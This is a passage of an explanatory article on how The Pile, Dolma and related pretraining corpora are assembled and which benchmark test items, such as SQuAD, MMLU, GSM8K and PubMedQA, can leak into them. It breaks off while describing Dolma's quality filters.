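# The Pile, Dolma and Nemotron-CC: what the corpora contain and which benchmarks they overlap

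## What goes into a pretraining corpus and how test questions get there

A pretraining corpus is the text a language model learns from before any training on instructions or particular tasks. The model repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or part of a word), and training adjusts it after each batch of errors. Open corpora now contain trillions of tokens, mostly from web pages. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items that researchers use to score and compare models. Benchmarks and corpora both draw on the public internet, so a corpus can contain questions that later appear in a benchmark. Researchers use the term "contamination" for the presence of benchmark test items, or close versions of them, in training data.

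Outsiders can rarely check whether a model's training text contains test questions. Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues (2024) point out in *Dolma* that the organisations behind the most powerful models withhold most details of their training text. Three large English corpora are exceptions: The Pile, from the research group EleutherAI; Dolma, from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI; and Nemotron-CC, from the chip maker NVIDIA. All three teams released the text and described how they made it, so anyone can search it for a test question.

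### From web crawl to corpus

Most corpora begin with Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that goes back to 2007. It consists of snapshots, each from one dated crawl. A snapshot holds the raw HTML of every page and a ready-made plain-text version, which keeps a lot of menus and other boilerplate.

The method used to extract text from HTML affects how well a model trained on that text performs. Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *DataComp-LM*, trained matched models of 1.4 billion parameters on the same pages, with the text extracted in three ways. They scored the models on 22 tasks, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect. The model trained on Common Crawl's own plain text scored 20.7, and the models trained on the output of two dedicated extraction programs scored 24.1 and 24.5. If a quiz page's answers are in a sidebar or a collapsible box, the extraction method can also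 determine whether they reach the corpus.

The next step is a language filter, a small classifier that estimates how likely a page is to be in English. For Dolma, Soldaini and colleagues kept pages that scored at least 0.5, which removed 61.7% of the data by size. The threshold for C4, an older corpus, was 0.99.

C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, contains about 156 billion tokens filtered from the April 2019 Common Crawl snapshot. Its quality filter uses simple rules to delete lines that lack closing punctuation or have fewer than three words, and pages with fewer than five sentences (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021, *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*). Another rule drops any page with a curly bracket (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024, *The FineWeb Datasets*). These rules affect which benchmark text stays in the corpus, though they weren't designed for that purpose. The line rule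 deletes an answer option such as "(B) mitosis" even when it keeps the question above it, and the bracket rule removes most computer code and many raw data files.

Newer corpora add a quality classifier, a small model that scores pages so that the higher-scoring ones can be kept. FineWeb-Edu is a set of 1.3 trillion tokens of web text that such a classifier rated as educational. According to *EngGPT2* (2026), a report on a language model trained partly on FineWeb-Edu, the classifier learned from 450,000 ratings that a larger model, Llama 3 70B, gave to web pages on a scale from 0 to 5. DCLM-baseline is a set of 3.8 trillion tokens for which Li and colleagues kept the highest-scoring tenth of pages. Their best classifier was trained to tell random web text from instruction-and-answer data and popular posts on a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, so it favours text that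 resembles questions and explanations. Seven-billion-parameter models trained on the pages it selected scored 3.5 points higher than those trained on pages selected using more conventional good examples, which came from Wikipedia, books and pages that Reddit users had linked to.

Deduplication removes repeated documents or paragraphs. Penedo and colleagues used a method called MinHash, which works on n-grams, runs of n consecutive words or tokens. They split each document into its overlapping 5-grams and computed 112 short fingerprints from them, arranged in 14 groups of 8. Two documents count as duplicates if all 8 fingerprints agree in at least one group. Let *s* be the share of the two documents' 5-grams that occur in both. Any one fingerprint then agrees with probability *s*, and the chance of catching the pair is

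1 − (1 − *s*⁸)¹⁴.

At *s* = 0.75 this is about 77%, and at *s* = 0.5 about 5%. The method is good at finding mirrored pages but poor at finding a short quotation inside a long page. A test question pasted into a blog post makes up a small part of the post, so deduplication will usually leave it in.

Deduplication also leaves many duplicates in place. When Penedo and colleagues removed duplicates across all 96 of their snapshots, models trained on the result barely improved. In one snapshot from 2013, the tenth of the text that survived was worse than the nine tenths they had removed. They decided to deduplicate each snapshot separately, so a page that stayed online for years can appear in the corpus many times. Su, Kong and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Nemotron-CC* that around 80% of both FineWeb-Edu and DCLM-baseline consists of near-duplicates.

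Many teams then mix in other sources, typically books, code, research papers and Wikipedia. Whether this helps depends on the web text. Li and colleagues found that adding such sources raised the score of a model trained on C4 from 23.7 to 25.9, but lowered that of a model trained on DCLM-baseline from 31.1 to 29.9. Finally, corpus makers can repeat the sources they favour. *The Pile* (Gao, Biderman and colleagues, 2021) includes English Wikipedia three times in each full pass through the corpus, which triples a model's exposure to benchmark passages from Wikipedia.

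### Where benchmark questions come from

Some benchmarks are built on passages from the web. For SQuAD, a reading test, Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) took paragraphs from 536 Wikipedia articles and paid crowdworkers to write 107,785 questions about them. The answer to each question is a stretch of the paragraph itself. The researchers asked workers to use their own words and disabled copying and pasting in the web form. The questions were therefore new when the workers wrote them, although the passages were already public.

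MMLU consists of 15,908 multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) reports that students gathered them from freely available online sources, including practice questions for the US medical licensing examination. The questions themselves were on the web before the benchmark existed, often with their answers.

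In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) describe GSM8K, a set of 8,500 school-level arithmetic word problems. They hired people to write every problem instead of scraping them from the web. The set still drew indirectly on web text, because the team gave the writers seed questions generated by the language model GPT-3, which they could use directly or change. The team posted the finished set on GitHub, the largest code-sharing site.

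SWE-bench tests programming on real software issues. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) began with about 90,000 proposed code changes from 12 popular Python projects on GitHub. They kept those that project maintainers had accepted, that resolved a reported issue and that also changed the project's tests. They then ran the tests before and after each change and kept only the changes that made at least one failing test pass, which left 2,294 tasks. All the reference solutions were public before the benchmark was released. The survey *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026) describes later benchmarks that extend the idea to other programming languages, visual material and longer tasks.

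Dated contests are the last kind. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination, or AIME, has two papers of 15 problems a year, with whole-number answers from 0 to 999. The 2025 papers took place on 6 and 12 February, according to *USA* (2026), a paper on training language agents that uses them as a test. A corpus finished in January 2025 cannot contain those papers, but a later one can. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025), which tests models on contests as soon as the problems appear, found strong signs of contamination in the 2024 AIME papers.

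### Routes into the corpus

Dodge and colleagues distinguish two ways a dataset can end up in Common Crawl. If its makers built it from web text, the crawl can contain that source text even if the benchmark is never published. Someone may also have uploaded the finished dataset. The difference shows up in QNLI, a test built from Wikipedia that asks whether a sentence answers a question. C4 contained 53.6% of its sentences but only 1.8% of its questions.

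In *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant*, Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues (2026) describe how new benchmarks soon spread to code repositories, discussion forums and derivative datasets, which makes them hard to exclude by blocking one address. Yet Dodge and colleagues saw no case in C4 where an uploaded dataset had brought in test questions with their answers. C4's rule against curly brackets may be part of the reason, since JSON, a common format for data files, uses them throughout.

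Test questions also enter corpora, more slowly, through documents that quote them. Research papers often print sample questions. The SQuAD paper reproduces a passage about rain with three questions and their answers, and the MMLU paper includes a law question about a salesman and a booby-trapped driveway. The Pile and Dolma both contain large collections of research papers. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy and Karmakar (2026) also name blog posts, teaching materials and written-up solutions as sources. They searched the web for 513 MMLU questions and found both substantial matching text and the correct answer for 13.8% of them. This figure indicates only exposure on the web, because a search engine's index is not a training corpus.

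Corpus builders sometimes include an entire dataset on purpose. Gao and colleagues put DeepMind's collection of mathematics problems into The Pile, along with the proceedings of the European Parliament and the emails of the energy company Enron. Any benchmark drawn from one of these datasets shares its text with The Pile.

The newest route is synthetic text. For Nemotron-CC, Su and colleagues had a language model write question-and-answer pairs about good web pages, some in multiple-choice form. One published example is a question about what flossing can prevent, with four options. If a page explains a fact that a benchmark also tests, the model may write a question very close to the test item without anyone copying it. Al-Lawati and colleagues point to a related risk in distillation, where developers train one model on the output of another that may have trained on the benchmark.

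Leaks also happen after pretraining, and searching the pretraining corpus doesn't reveal them. Reddy and Karmakar mention instruction-tuning sets that contain benchmark-like questions, and developers who deliberately add test items to raise their leaderboard rankings.

### Kinds of overlap

An invented science question shows how differently a corpus can overlap with a test:

*A covered glass of ice water stands on a table, and drops form on its outside. Where do the drops come from? (A) the air around the glass (B) the ice (C) cracks in the glass (D) the table.* The answer is A.

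| Kind of overlap | What the corpus holds |
|---|---|
| Copied question with its answer | The question, its four options and "Answer: A", on a quiz site or in a dataset file |
| Passage overlap | An encyclopedia paragraph on condensation from which the test maker wrote the question, but not the question or its answer |
| Semantic duplicate | "You fill a tumbler with iced water, put a lid on it and soon find the outside wet. What is the source of that moisture? The surrounding air." |
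| Resemblance to a distribution-related dataset | Many other school science questions with four options, about magnets or plants, but neither this question nor any other from its dataset |

A copied question can also appear without its answer, for example in a forum post from a pupil asking for help. Dodge and colleagues count such cases separately, because a model trained on the question alone could not have memorised the solution. A copied passage can also expose the answer in a test like SQuAD, because the passage contains the answer's words, though nothing marks them as the answer.

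Simple searches miss semantic duplicates, which are training texts that have the same meaning as a test item but use different words. Long shared n-grams are the usual sign of copied text. The question about the glass has 22 words before its options, so it contains ten different 13-grams, and a match on any of them would reveal a verbatim copy. The version with the tumbler doesn't share even two consecutive words with it.

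A distribution-related dataset is not in the corpus but has the same kind of source, style and format as text that is. Most people would not call this contamination, but a model trained on the corpus may still learn what the test questions look like, much as a student does from working through practice questions.

### What to ask of a corpus and a benchmark

A reader can predict a good deal about overlap before running any search by checking whether the benchmark and the corpus share a source. SQuAD and The Pile both draw on Wikipedia, so they almost certainly share passages. SWE-bench is drawn from GitHub, so it overlaps in the same way with any corpus that contains plenty of GitHub code. This overlap has affected the leading models. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (February 2026), which covers a more reliable version of the benchmark, reports that for certain tasks,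 every frontier model the company tested could reproduce the original human fix or exact details of the problem statement.

Dates also limit which benchmarks a corpus can contain. C4 dates from April 2019 and GSM8K from October 2021, so C4 cannot contain GSM8K. C4 also predates MMLU, but it may well contain the practice-exam pages from which students later collected MMLU's questions. When a benchmark's questions were collected from existing pages, the date to check is that of the source page, which is usually earlier than the benchmark and often unknown. Nemotron-CC draws on snapshots from 2013 to 2024, which is late enough to include copies of SQuAD, MMLU and GSM8K but too early for the 2025 AIME exams.

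Filters also affect which test questions stay in a corpus. C4's line rule tends to break up multiple-choice questions, while a classifier that favors educational prose or clear explanations tends to keep pages with school and exam questions. Some teams decontaminate their data, meaning that they remove training text that matches benchmark items. FineMath, a collection of mathematical web pages that also went into *EngGPT2*, excludes samples that share a 13-gram with any of four test sets, including GSM8K and MMLU. Such a filter would catch the copied question about the glass but miss the reworded one about the tumbler. Li and colleagues left test items in their raw pool of 240 trillion tokens and released tools for finding them.

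### Why old benchmarks still matter

MMLU dates from 2020 and ARC, a set of multiple-choice school science questions, from 2018. Tests this old are of little use for evaluating the strongest models of 2026, but they are still useful for comparing the small models that teams use to choose training data.

Training a full-sized model to test every filter is too expensive, so Penedo and colleagues trained more than 70 smaller ones, with 1.7 billion parameters each, and compared models that differed only in their data. They chose eight benchmarks, including ARC and MMLU, whose scores varied little between runs, rose steadily during training and stayed above chance at that size. Li and colleagues ran 416 baseline experiments with MMLU as one of three main measures. The ranking of ten data recipes at small scale predicted the ranking at 7 billion parameters well, with a correlation of 0.84 for their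 smallest models and 0.98 for models of 2.8 billion parameters.

Su and colleagues sorted web pages into 20 groups by classifier score, continued training a partly trained model on each group, and assigned quality labels according to the average result on nine tasks. In Nemotron-CC, "high quality" therefore means in part "raises benchmark scores". A benchmark can shape a corpus in this way even if none of its test items leak into it. Balunovic and colleagues count using benchmark scores to select models as a form of contamination. That stretches the word, but the worry is reasonable, because a score is weaker evidence once people have used it to choose the training text.

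These experiments date from 2024, and the evidence that MMLU and ARC still influence the choice of data in 2026 is indirect. The developers of *EngGPT2*, which appeared in March 2026, trained on FineWeb-Edu, a corpus its makers had justified by its gains on those two tests. The FineMath filter also protects both tests. Reddy and Karmakar's audit of six large models, also published in March 2026, used MMLU as its benchmark.

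## The Pile: 22 hand-picked sources

The Pile is an 825.18 GiB corpus of mostly English text (a GiB is slightly more than a billion bytes). Gao and colleagues combined a small sample of Common Crawl with 21 other sources because earlier work suggested that models trained on more varied text performed better on unfamiliar subjects. *Datasheet for the Pile* (Biderman, Bicheno and Gao, 2022) reports that volunteers at EleutherAI gathered the text in the summer of 2020 and released it on 1 January 2021. GSM8K and SWE-bench appeared later, so the Pile can't contain finished copies of them, but it does contain the source text of many older benchmarks.

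### Composition and weights

| Group and total weight | Part | Contents | Raw size (GiB) | Passes | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web, 28.1% | Pile-CC | Filtered Common Crawl pages | 227.12 | 1 | 18.11% |
| | OpenWebText2 | Pages linked from Reddit | 62.77 | 2 | 10.01% |
| Academic, 27.1% | PubMed Central | Full biomedical papers | 90.27 | 2 | 14.40% |
| | ArXiv | Preprints, mainly mathematics, physics and computing | 56.21 | 2 | 8.96% |
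| | PubMed Abstracts | Titles and abstracts of biomedical papers | 19.26 | 2 | 3.07% |
| | PhilPapers | Philosophy papers | 2.38 | 2 | 0.38% |
| | NIH ExPorter | Summaries of US health research grants | 1.89 | 2 | 0.30% |
| Books, 15.0% | Books3 | Published fiction and non-fiction | 100.96 | 1.5 | 12.07% |
| | Gutenberg (PG-19) | Books from before 1919 | 10.88 | 2.5 | 2.17% |
| | BookCorpus2 | Self-published books | 6.30 | 1.5 | 0.75% |
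| Code, 12.7% | GitHub | Files from code repositories | 95.16 | 1 | 7.59% |
| | Stack Exchange | Questions with highly rated answers | 32.20 | 2 | 5.13% |
| Legal, 9.8% | FreeLaw | US court opinions | 51.15 | 1.5 | 6.12% |
| | USPTO Backgrounds | Background sections of US patents | 22.90 | 2 | 3.65% |
| Dialogue, 3.7% | OpenSubtitles | Film and television subtitles | 12.98 | 1.5 | 1.55% |
| | Ubuntu IRC | Chat logs on the Ubuntu operating system | 5.52 | 2 | 0.88% |
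| | Hacker News | Comment threads on technology news | 3.90 | 2 | 0.62% |
| | YouTube Subtitles | Captions written by people | 3.73 | 2 | 0.60% |
| Other, 3.6% | Wikipedia | English Wikipedia | 6.38 | 3 | 1.53% |
| | DM Mathematics | Computer-generated problems with answers | 7.75 | 2 | 1.24% |
| | EuroParl | European Parliament proceedings, 21 languages | 4.59 | 2 | 0.73% |
| | Enron Emails | Emails of Enron staff | 0.88 | 2 | 0.14% |

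Stack Exchange is a network of 365 sites on many subjects, but it is listed under code because most of its documents come from the programming site Stack Overflow.

A source's raw size is the amount of text in one copy, and its passes are the number of times a model reads that copy in one full run through the corpus. Multiplying the two gives its effective size, and its weight is its share of the total effective size, 1,254.20 GiB. English Wikipedia has a raw size of 6.38 GiB and three passes, so its effective size is 19.13 GiB, or 1.53% of the total. If no source were repeated, its share would be 0.77%. Pile-CC, which a model reads only once, makes up 27.5% of the raw text but has a weight of 18.1%.

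Gao and colleagues set the weights mainly by the type and size of each source. They favoured academic text, which they considered the best, and small sources that would otherwise have had little effect. No source has more than three passes. The released files include the repeats, which inflate match counts. A search for a Wikipedia sentence should find about three copies even if the sentence appears nowhere else.

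Whether a given test item is in the Pile depends more on how much of the original source the team took than on that part's weight. For Pile-CC, the largest part, the team divided the list of Common Crawl files from 2013 to 2020 into 3,679 chunks and processed 22 of them, about 0.6%. A quality classifier then kept roughly a quarter of that text. For GitHub, they gathered files of up to 100 kB from projects with more than 100 stars (GitHub's version of likes) and used a random 15% of the result. The size limit also excludes many data files, where a finished test set would usually be.

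Wikipedia's weight is a twelfth of Pile-CC's, but the Pile contains all of a March 2020 copy of Wikipedia. It also contains everything PubMed Central held in June 2020, except what was lost in conversion. A quiz question on an obscure website, by contrast, probably isn't in the Pile.

### Public datasets from the same sources

SQuAD is the clearest case of a benchmark that overlaps with Wikipedia. Rajpurkar and colleagues drew its articles at random from the 10,000 most prominent in English Wikipedia, ranked by the links between articles, and extracted 23,215 paragraphs. Some paragraphs will have changed before EleutherAI took its copy, because popular articles are edited often, but the facts needed to answer the questions mostly stay the same. WikiText also consists of Wikipedia text, but it has no questions. It measures how well a model predicts the articles word by word, so a model trained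 on copies of its test articles has been trained on the test itself.

LAMBADA probably overlaps with the Pile too. It gives a model a passage from a novel and asks for the last word. *The LAMBADA dataset* (2016) describes 10,022 such passages, averaging about 75 tokens each, from 2,663 novels. The novels come from BookCorpus, a collection of 11,038 self-published books. EleutherAI had trouble obtaining the original BookCorpus, so it downloaded 17,868 books from the self-publishing site Smashwords instead. The new collection probably includes many of the LAMBADA novels, although some authors may have withdrawn or revised their books. Where a novel is present, the whole test item is present too, because the answer is the next word in the book. This overlap is closer to a copied question and answer than to the passage overlap in SQuAD.

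In the Children's Book Test (CBT), a model has to restore a word removed from a sentence in a children's book. The books come from Project Gutenberg, a free library of mostly out-of-copyright works. Many of the classics the test could draw on predate 1919, so they are likely to be in the Pile's Gutenberg part. A reader can guess some CBT answers from the sentence alone, as the survey *Neural Machine Reading Comprehension* (2019) notes, so having read the book adds little for those items.

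*PubMedQA* (Jin, Dhingra and colleagues, 2019) is a dataset of medical research questions answered with yes, no or maybe, such as "Do preoperative statins reduce atrial fibrillation after coronary artery bypass grafting?" Each question comes from a paper's title, sometimes with changes. The context is the paper's abstract without its conclusion, and the conclusion serves as a long answer. The dataset has 1,000 items labelled by experts, 61,200 unlabelled ones and 211,300 generated by a program.

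For PubMed Abstracts, EleutherAI joined each title to its abstract. When a PubMedQA question is an unchanged title, the Pile document contains the question, the context and the long answer in that order, and lacks only the one-word label. A model that had memorized the long answer could usually work out the label. Not every PubMedQA paper will be in this subset, because the team discarded about a third of the records for missing or malformed text. They also left out papers already in PubMed Central, whose full text is elsewhere in the Pile.

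Legal benchmarks differ a lot in how much they share with FreeLaw, which has about 3.6 million documents from US federal and state courts. In CaseHOLD (2021), a model reads part of a court opinion that cites an earlier case and has to choose which of five statements gives the earlier court's ruling. The correct statement comes from the opinion, where the judge put it in parentheses after the citation. If FreeLaw has that opinion, the Pile contains both the prompt and the answer, though not the four wrong options. CUAD (2021) tests whether models can find important clauses in commercial contracts, which were taken from company filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. A collection of court opinions would contain at most a few quoted clauses from these contracts.

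### Parts that are themselves research datasets

DM Mathematics is a set of problems that DeepMind generated by computer. Each problem is followed directly by its answer. One sample asks for the second derivative of −91419126*m*² − 162128943*m* and gives −182838252 on the next line. Gao and colleagues took the dataset's easy, medium and hard problems, which DeepMind had provided for training, but according to the datasheet, the Pile contains the entire dataset. Either way, the Pile includes a million documents of such problems, each with up to 8 KiB of text. For a model trained on the Pile, new problems from the same generator would closely resemble the training data.

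*Compressive Transformers for Long-Range Sequence Modelling* (2019) proposed PG-19, a set of 28,752 books, as a benchmark of how well models predict very long texts. According to the datasheet, the Pile includes all of PG-19, but the datasheet lists only 28,602 books. The difference of 150 matches the combined size of the benchmark's validation set (50 books) and test set (100 books), so the Pile probably contains only the training set. A test book could still be in another part of the Pile, for instance as a later reprint in Books3.

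EuroParl is a standard resource for machine translation. Biderman and colleagues point out that the Pile stores versions of the same speech in different languages as separate documents. The corpus would therefore contain the source sentences and reference translations of a test drawn from EuroParl, but nothing in the text links the two. By contrast, when a video in YouTube Subtitles has captions in several languages, EleutherAI placed them one after another for each minute of the video, so translations appear next to each other in the training text.

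Researchers have used the Enron emails to test programs that sort messages. EleutherAI extracted only the body of each email for the Pile, so the corpus overlaps with the test inputs but omits any answers stored outside the text, such as the folder where an employee filed the email.

### What the team removed and what it left in

The Pile contains some benchmark test items because Gao and colleagues did not filter them out of the released corpus. They removed text that shared a 13-gram with their test sets only when training models to compare the Pile with other corpora. They reasoned that nobody can foresee which benchmarks people will use, so any list they chose would become outdated or hinder new tests. Instead, they asked anyone who trains on the Pile to remove overlap with their own benchmarks, and expected little loss from this because test sets are tiny compared with the corpus.

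The first argument is right about future benchmarks, but it doesn't explain why EleutherAI couldn't also have offered a version filtered for the benchmarks that existed in 2020. This leaves the filtering to each later user. The datasheet lists GPT-Neo, GPT-J, GPT-NeoX, Jurassic-1 and Wu Dao among the models trained on the Pile. To judge one of these models' scores, a reader has to find out what its developers removed from the corpus.

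The team also used the Pile as a benchmark. They set aside a validation set and a test set, each a random 0.1% of the documents and more than 1 GiB. They deleted every training document identical to a held-out one, but near-copies could remain because they lacked the memory to deduplicate the whole corpus. They removed duplicates only within Pile-CC and within OpenWebText2, which shrank them by 26% and 28% respectively. A paper posted both as a preprint and in PubMed Central could therefore have one version in the training text and the other in the test set. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the splits may share documents.

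### How far the parts differ from web text

The held-out text makes it possible to measure how much a model gains from having trained on the same kind of source. The measure is bits per byte. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, and its loss ℓ is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Losses per token are hard to compare between models that divide text into tokens differently, so Gao and colleagues convert them:

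bits per byte = (*L*ₜ / *L*ᵦ) × ℓ / ln 2,

where *L*ₜ is the length of the text in tokens and *L*ᵦ its length in bytes. Across the Pile there are 0.293 tokens to a byte, so a loss of 2.23 per token comes to 0.94 bits per byte. Uncompressed text takes 8 bits per byte. A model that scores 0.94 could in principle compress the text to about 12% of its size, and lower scores are better.

The team trained three models with the same design and 1.3 billion parameters, each on about 40 GB of text. One was trained on the Pile, one on the English part of CC-100 (a filtered Common Crawl corpus), and one on raw Common Crawl text. The table compares them on six parts of the Pile's test set and adds results for GPT-3, which the team tested on a tenth of most parts.

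| Test text | Trained on the Pile | Trained on CC-100 | Trained on raw Common Crawl | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 0.56 | 1.65 | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| PubMed Central | 0.63 | 1.13 | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| ArXiv | 0.79 | 1.82 | 1.26 | 0.77 |
| Wikipedia | 0.90 | 1.18 | 1.03 | 0.60 |
| Books3 | 1.07 | 1.23 | 1.14 | 0.71 |
| Pile-CC | 1.00 | 1.09 | 1.03 | 0.71 |

The choice of training corpus hardly matters on ordinary web pages, but on code and research papers the CC-100 model needs two to three times as many bits as the Pile model. Part of that gap comes from CC-100's filter, which discarded pages that a model trained on Wikipedia predicted too poorly or too well. Pages full of code or formulas would often fail this test. Training on raw Common Crawl instead closes about two thirds of the gap on GitHub and half on ArXiv. The web evidently contains a fair amount of technical text, and filtering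 for encyclopedic prose removes much of it.

Gao and colleagues also compared their model with a version of GPT-3 that they presume had 175 billion parameters, over 130 times as many as their own. GPT-3 is far better on books, web pages and Wikipedia, which resemble its training text. The smaller model roughly matches it on GitHub, PubMed Central and ArXiv. Near-copies shared between the training text and the test set may have helped the smaller model, especially on GitHub, where many projects include the same library files. Even so, training on specialised sources seems to have made up for a very large difference in size.

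That gain didn't carry over to every test drawn from a type of source in the Pile. After the 13-gram filter, the Pile model scored much better on WikiText than the CC-100 model, with a perplexity of 5.59 against 8.27. (Perplexity is roughly the number of tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better.) On LAMBADA the two were almost level, at 50.1% and 49.7% correct, although books make up 15% of the Pile. The filter removes the test passages but leaves the rest of Wikipedia and the other novels in place. Familiarity with a source apparently helps more with predicting all of a text than with predicting one word that depends on the plot.

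### Books3 and access to the Pile

Books3 contains 196,640 books from Bibliotik, a private file-sharing site. The independent developer Shawn Presser prepared the collection, and the Eye, an online archive, hosted it. Nearly all of the books are under copyright. Gao and colleagues wanted them because long, coherent texts teach a model to keep track of distant context. They argued that non-commercial use for training was fair use under US law, but conceded that the rights holders had not authorised the host to post the books. They also released code that let users rebuild the Pile without any part they objected to.

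In 2023 the Danish anti-piracy group Rights Alliance got the Eye to take down Books3. Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) note in *The Common Pile v0.1* that the Pile as a whole has also been the target of takedown notices under US copyright law. Copies still circulate, some without the disputed parts. A copy without Books3 lacks 12% of the text that models such as GPT-J learned from, so failing to find a test item in it doesn't prove that those models never saw the item.

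### The Common Pile

The Common Pile is a follow-up from June 2025 by a group that included several EleutherAI researchers. It contains only public-domain text and text under open licences, which let anyone use, change and share the work. It has 30 sources and 7.6 TB of text, which filtering reduces to 1.8 TB. Kandpal and colleagues then weighted the sources to make a training mix of about a trillion tokens.

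The licence rule changed the proportions. General web pages fell from 28% of the Pile to about 9% of the new mix, because few sites carry an open licence. Books fell from 15% to between 4% and 5%, even counting open textbooks. Research papers rose from 27% to about 34%. Code, Stack Exchange and GitHub discussions make up nearly a third of the new mix. Wikipedia and its sister projects make up 8.6%, more than five times Wikipedia's share of the Pile, and appear six times in the training data.

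These changes also affect which benchmarks the corpus overlaps with. SQuAD's passages are more prominent than before, while recent novels of the kind used in LAMBADA are mostly gone. The corpus has no separate collection of PubMed abstracts, so PubMedQA's source text comes mainly from openly licensed papers. The Project Gutenberg part deliberately includes the books in PG-19, apparently even those in the test set. The corpus also adds GitHub issues, proposed changes and comments from openly licensed projects, whereas the Pile had only the code files. SWE-bench takes its problem descriptions from this kind of discussion.

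The mix of sources also seems to affect scores on tests that weren't copied into it. Kandpal and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens and compared it with five others of the same size and training length. It scored highest on HumanEval, a programming test, with 36.5 against at most 27.6 for the others. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene, it came last, with 62.6 against 70.3 to 77.6. The researchers point to earlier work linking HellaSwag scores to personal blogs, tutorials and writing about hobbies, which are scarce in the Common Pile. The pattern fits what the corpus contains, but the models also differed in other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the sources.

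One source, a collection of openly licensed task datasets, overlaps with benchmarks by design. Kandpal and colleagues included it to familiarise the model with question formats. It contains SQuAD, GSM8K, CaseHOLD, CUAD and TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. For most of these, the corpus may contain only the training questions, which are meant for training models. TruthfulQA has no training set, so any of its questions in the corpus are probably test questions. The collection makes up only 0.5% of the main mix, but its share rises to about 4.5% in the last phase of training, when developers concentrate on their best text.

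To check whether this collection of datasets gave their corpus an unfair advantage, Kandpal and colleagues trained two smaller models, one with the collection and one without. Without it, the average over seven tests fell from 40.8 to 40.0, and only HellaSwag dropped noticeably, by 2.3 points. They had excluded one test, Winogrande, because it was in the collection, and described the remaining seven as unseen. That isn't quite true of CommonsenseQA, since another dataset in the collection, CoS-E, consists of CommonsenseQA questions with written explanations. The model trained with the collection did slightly worse on that test, scoring 29.6 against 30.8. The experiment therefore gives no sign that the collection inflated the reported average. It doesn't measure the effect on SQuAD, GSM8K or TruthfulQA, which weren't among the seven tests.

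## Dolma: mostly web text, with code, papers, Reddit and books

Dolma is an English corpus that the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) uses to train its OLMo language models. Ai2 has released several versions since August 2023. Soldaini and colleagues give the fullest account of version 1.6, from January 2024. That version has 3,059 billion tokens, about eight times as many as the Pile. Web pages make up 81% of it, compared with 28% of the Pile.

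### Composition and dates

| Source | Contents | Tokens (billions) | Share | Latest text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | Web pages from 25 snapshots | 2,281 | 74.6% | February 2023 |
| C4 | Web pages, filtered a second time | 198 | 6.5% | April 2019 |
| The Stack | Code from GitHub | 411 | 13.4% | March 2023 |
| Reddit | Posts and comments | 89 | 2.9% | March 2023 |
| peS2o | Research papers | 70 | 2.3% | March 2023 |
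| Project Gutenberg | Out-of-copyright books | 6.0 | 0.2% | April 2023 |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | Encyclopedia articles and textbooks | 4.3 | 0.1% | March 2023 |

The split between the two web parts, which together hold 2,479 billion tokens, comes from the dataset card by Soldaini and colleagues. Much of this text is formal writing, and the three websites that contribute the most tokens are Google Patents, *Nature* and the journal publisher Frontiers. Unlike the Pile, the release doesn't repeat any source, and users decide how much of each source to train on.

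Some of Dolma's sources overlap with those used to build benchmarks. Dolma includes all of English Wikipedia, so it has most of the paragraphs used in SQuAD. Its Gutenberg books probably include many of those in PG-19 and the Children's Book Test, and its research papers probably include some of the abstracts in PubMedQA. LAMBADA's passages come from self-published novels. Dolma has no collection of these, and the team avoided Books3 because of the lawsuits over it, so the passages could only come in through web pages.

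The Common Crawl snapshots run from 2020-05 to 2023-06, where the second number is the week of the year, and nothing in version 1.6 is later than spring 2023. Version 1.6 therefore can't contain the finished SWE-bench, which was released later that year, or the AIME papers of 2024 and 2025. The 2023 AIME took place at about the time the last snapshot closed, so its problems are more likely to be in the Reddit data than in the web pages. Version 1.6 could contain SQuAD, ARC, MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval, which had all been public for at least a year. It could also contain much of the code behind SWE-bench. If a project has a permissive licence and its maintainers accepted a fix before March 2023, The Stack may well include the corrected file.

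### What the web pipeline does to a quiz page

Suppose a website posts twenty school science questions, each with four options on separate lines and then a line such as "Answer: A". Soldaini and colleagues don't report what their pipeline does to such pages, so what follows is inferred from their rules.

The pipeline starts with CCNet, an existing program for processing Common Crawl. CCNet filters pages by language. It also divides each snapshot into sets of up to 20 GB and deletes paragraphs that recur within a set. A paragraph here is any text that ends in a line break, even a single line. Deduplication removes about 70% of all paragraphs, mostly headers and menus. Lines such as "Answer: A" and "All of the above" occur on so many pages that this step would probably delete them too but keep the questions.

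Deduplication by web address then removes 53.2% of the documents, so a page that Common Crawl visited in every snapshot appears only once, unlike in FineWeb. Removing documents with identical text eliminates another 14.9%. A copy of the quiz on a second site would not be removed in this step if that site had put its own name at the top.

The quality filters then look at the page as a piece of writing. Most of them are the Gopher rules, which DeepMind devised for a language model of that name. They drop a page if

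- it has fewer than 50 words or more than 100,000,
- fewer than 80% of its words contain a letter,
- more than 90% of its lines start with a bullet point,
- more than 30% of its lines are repeats, or
- it lacks at least two of eight common words such as "the" and "with".

The twenty-question page should pass. A page containing only the question about the glass of ice water, its options and its answer has about 40 words and would fail. A sheet of bare sums would also fail.

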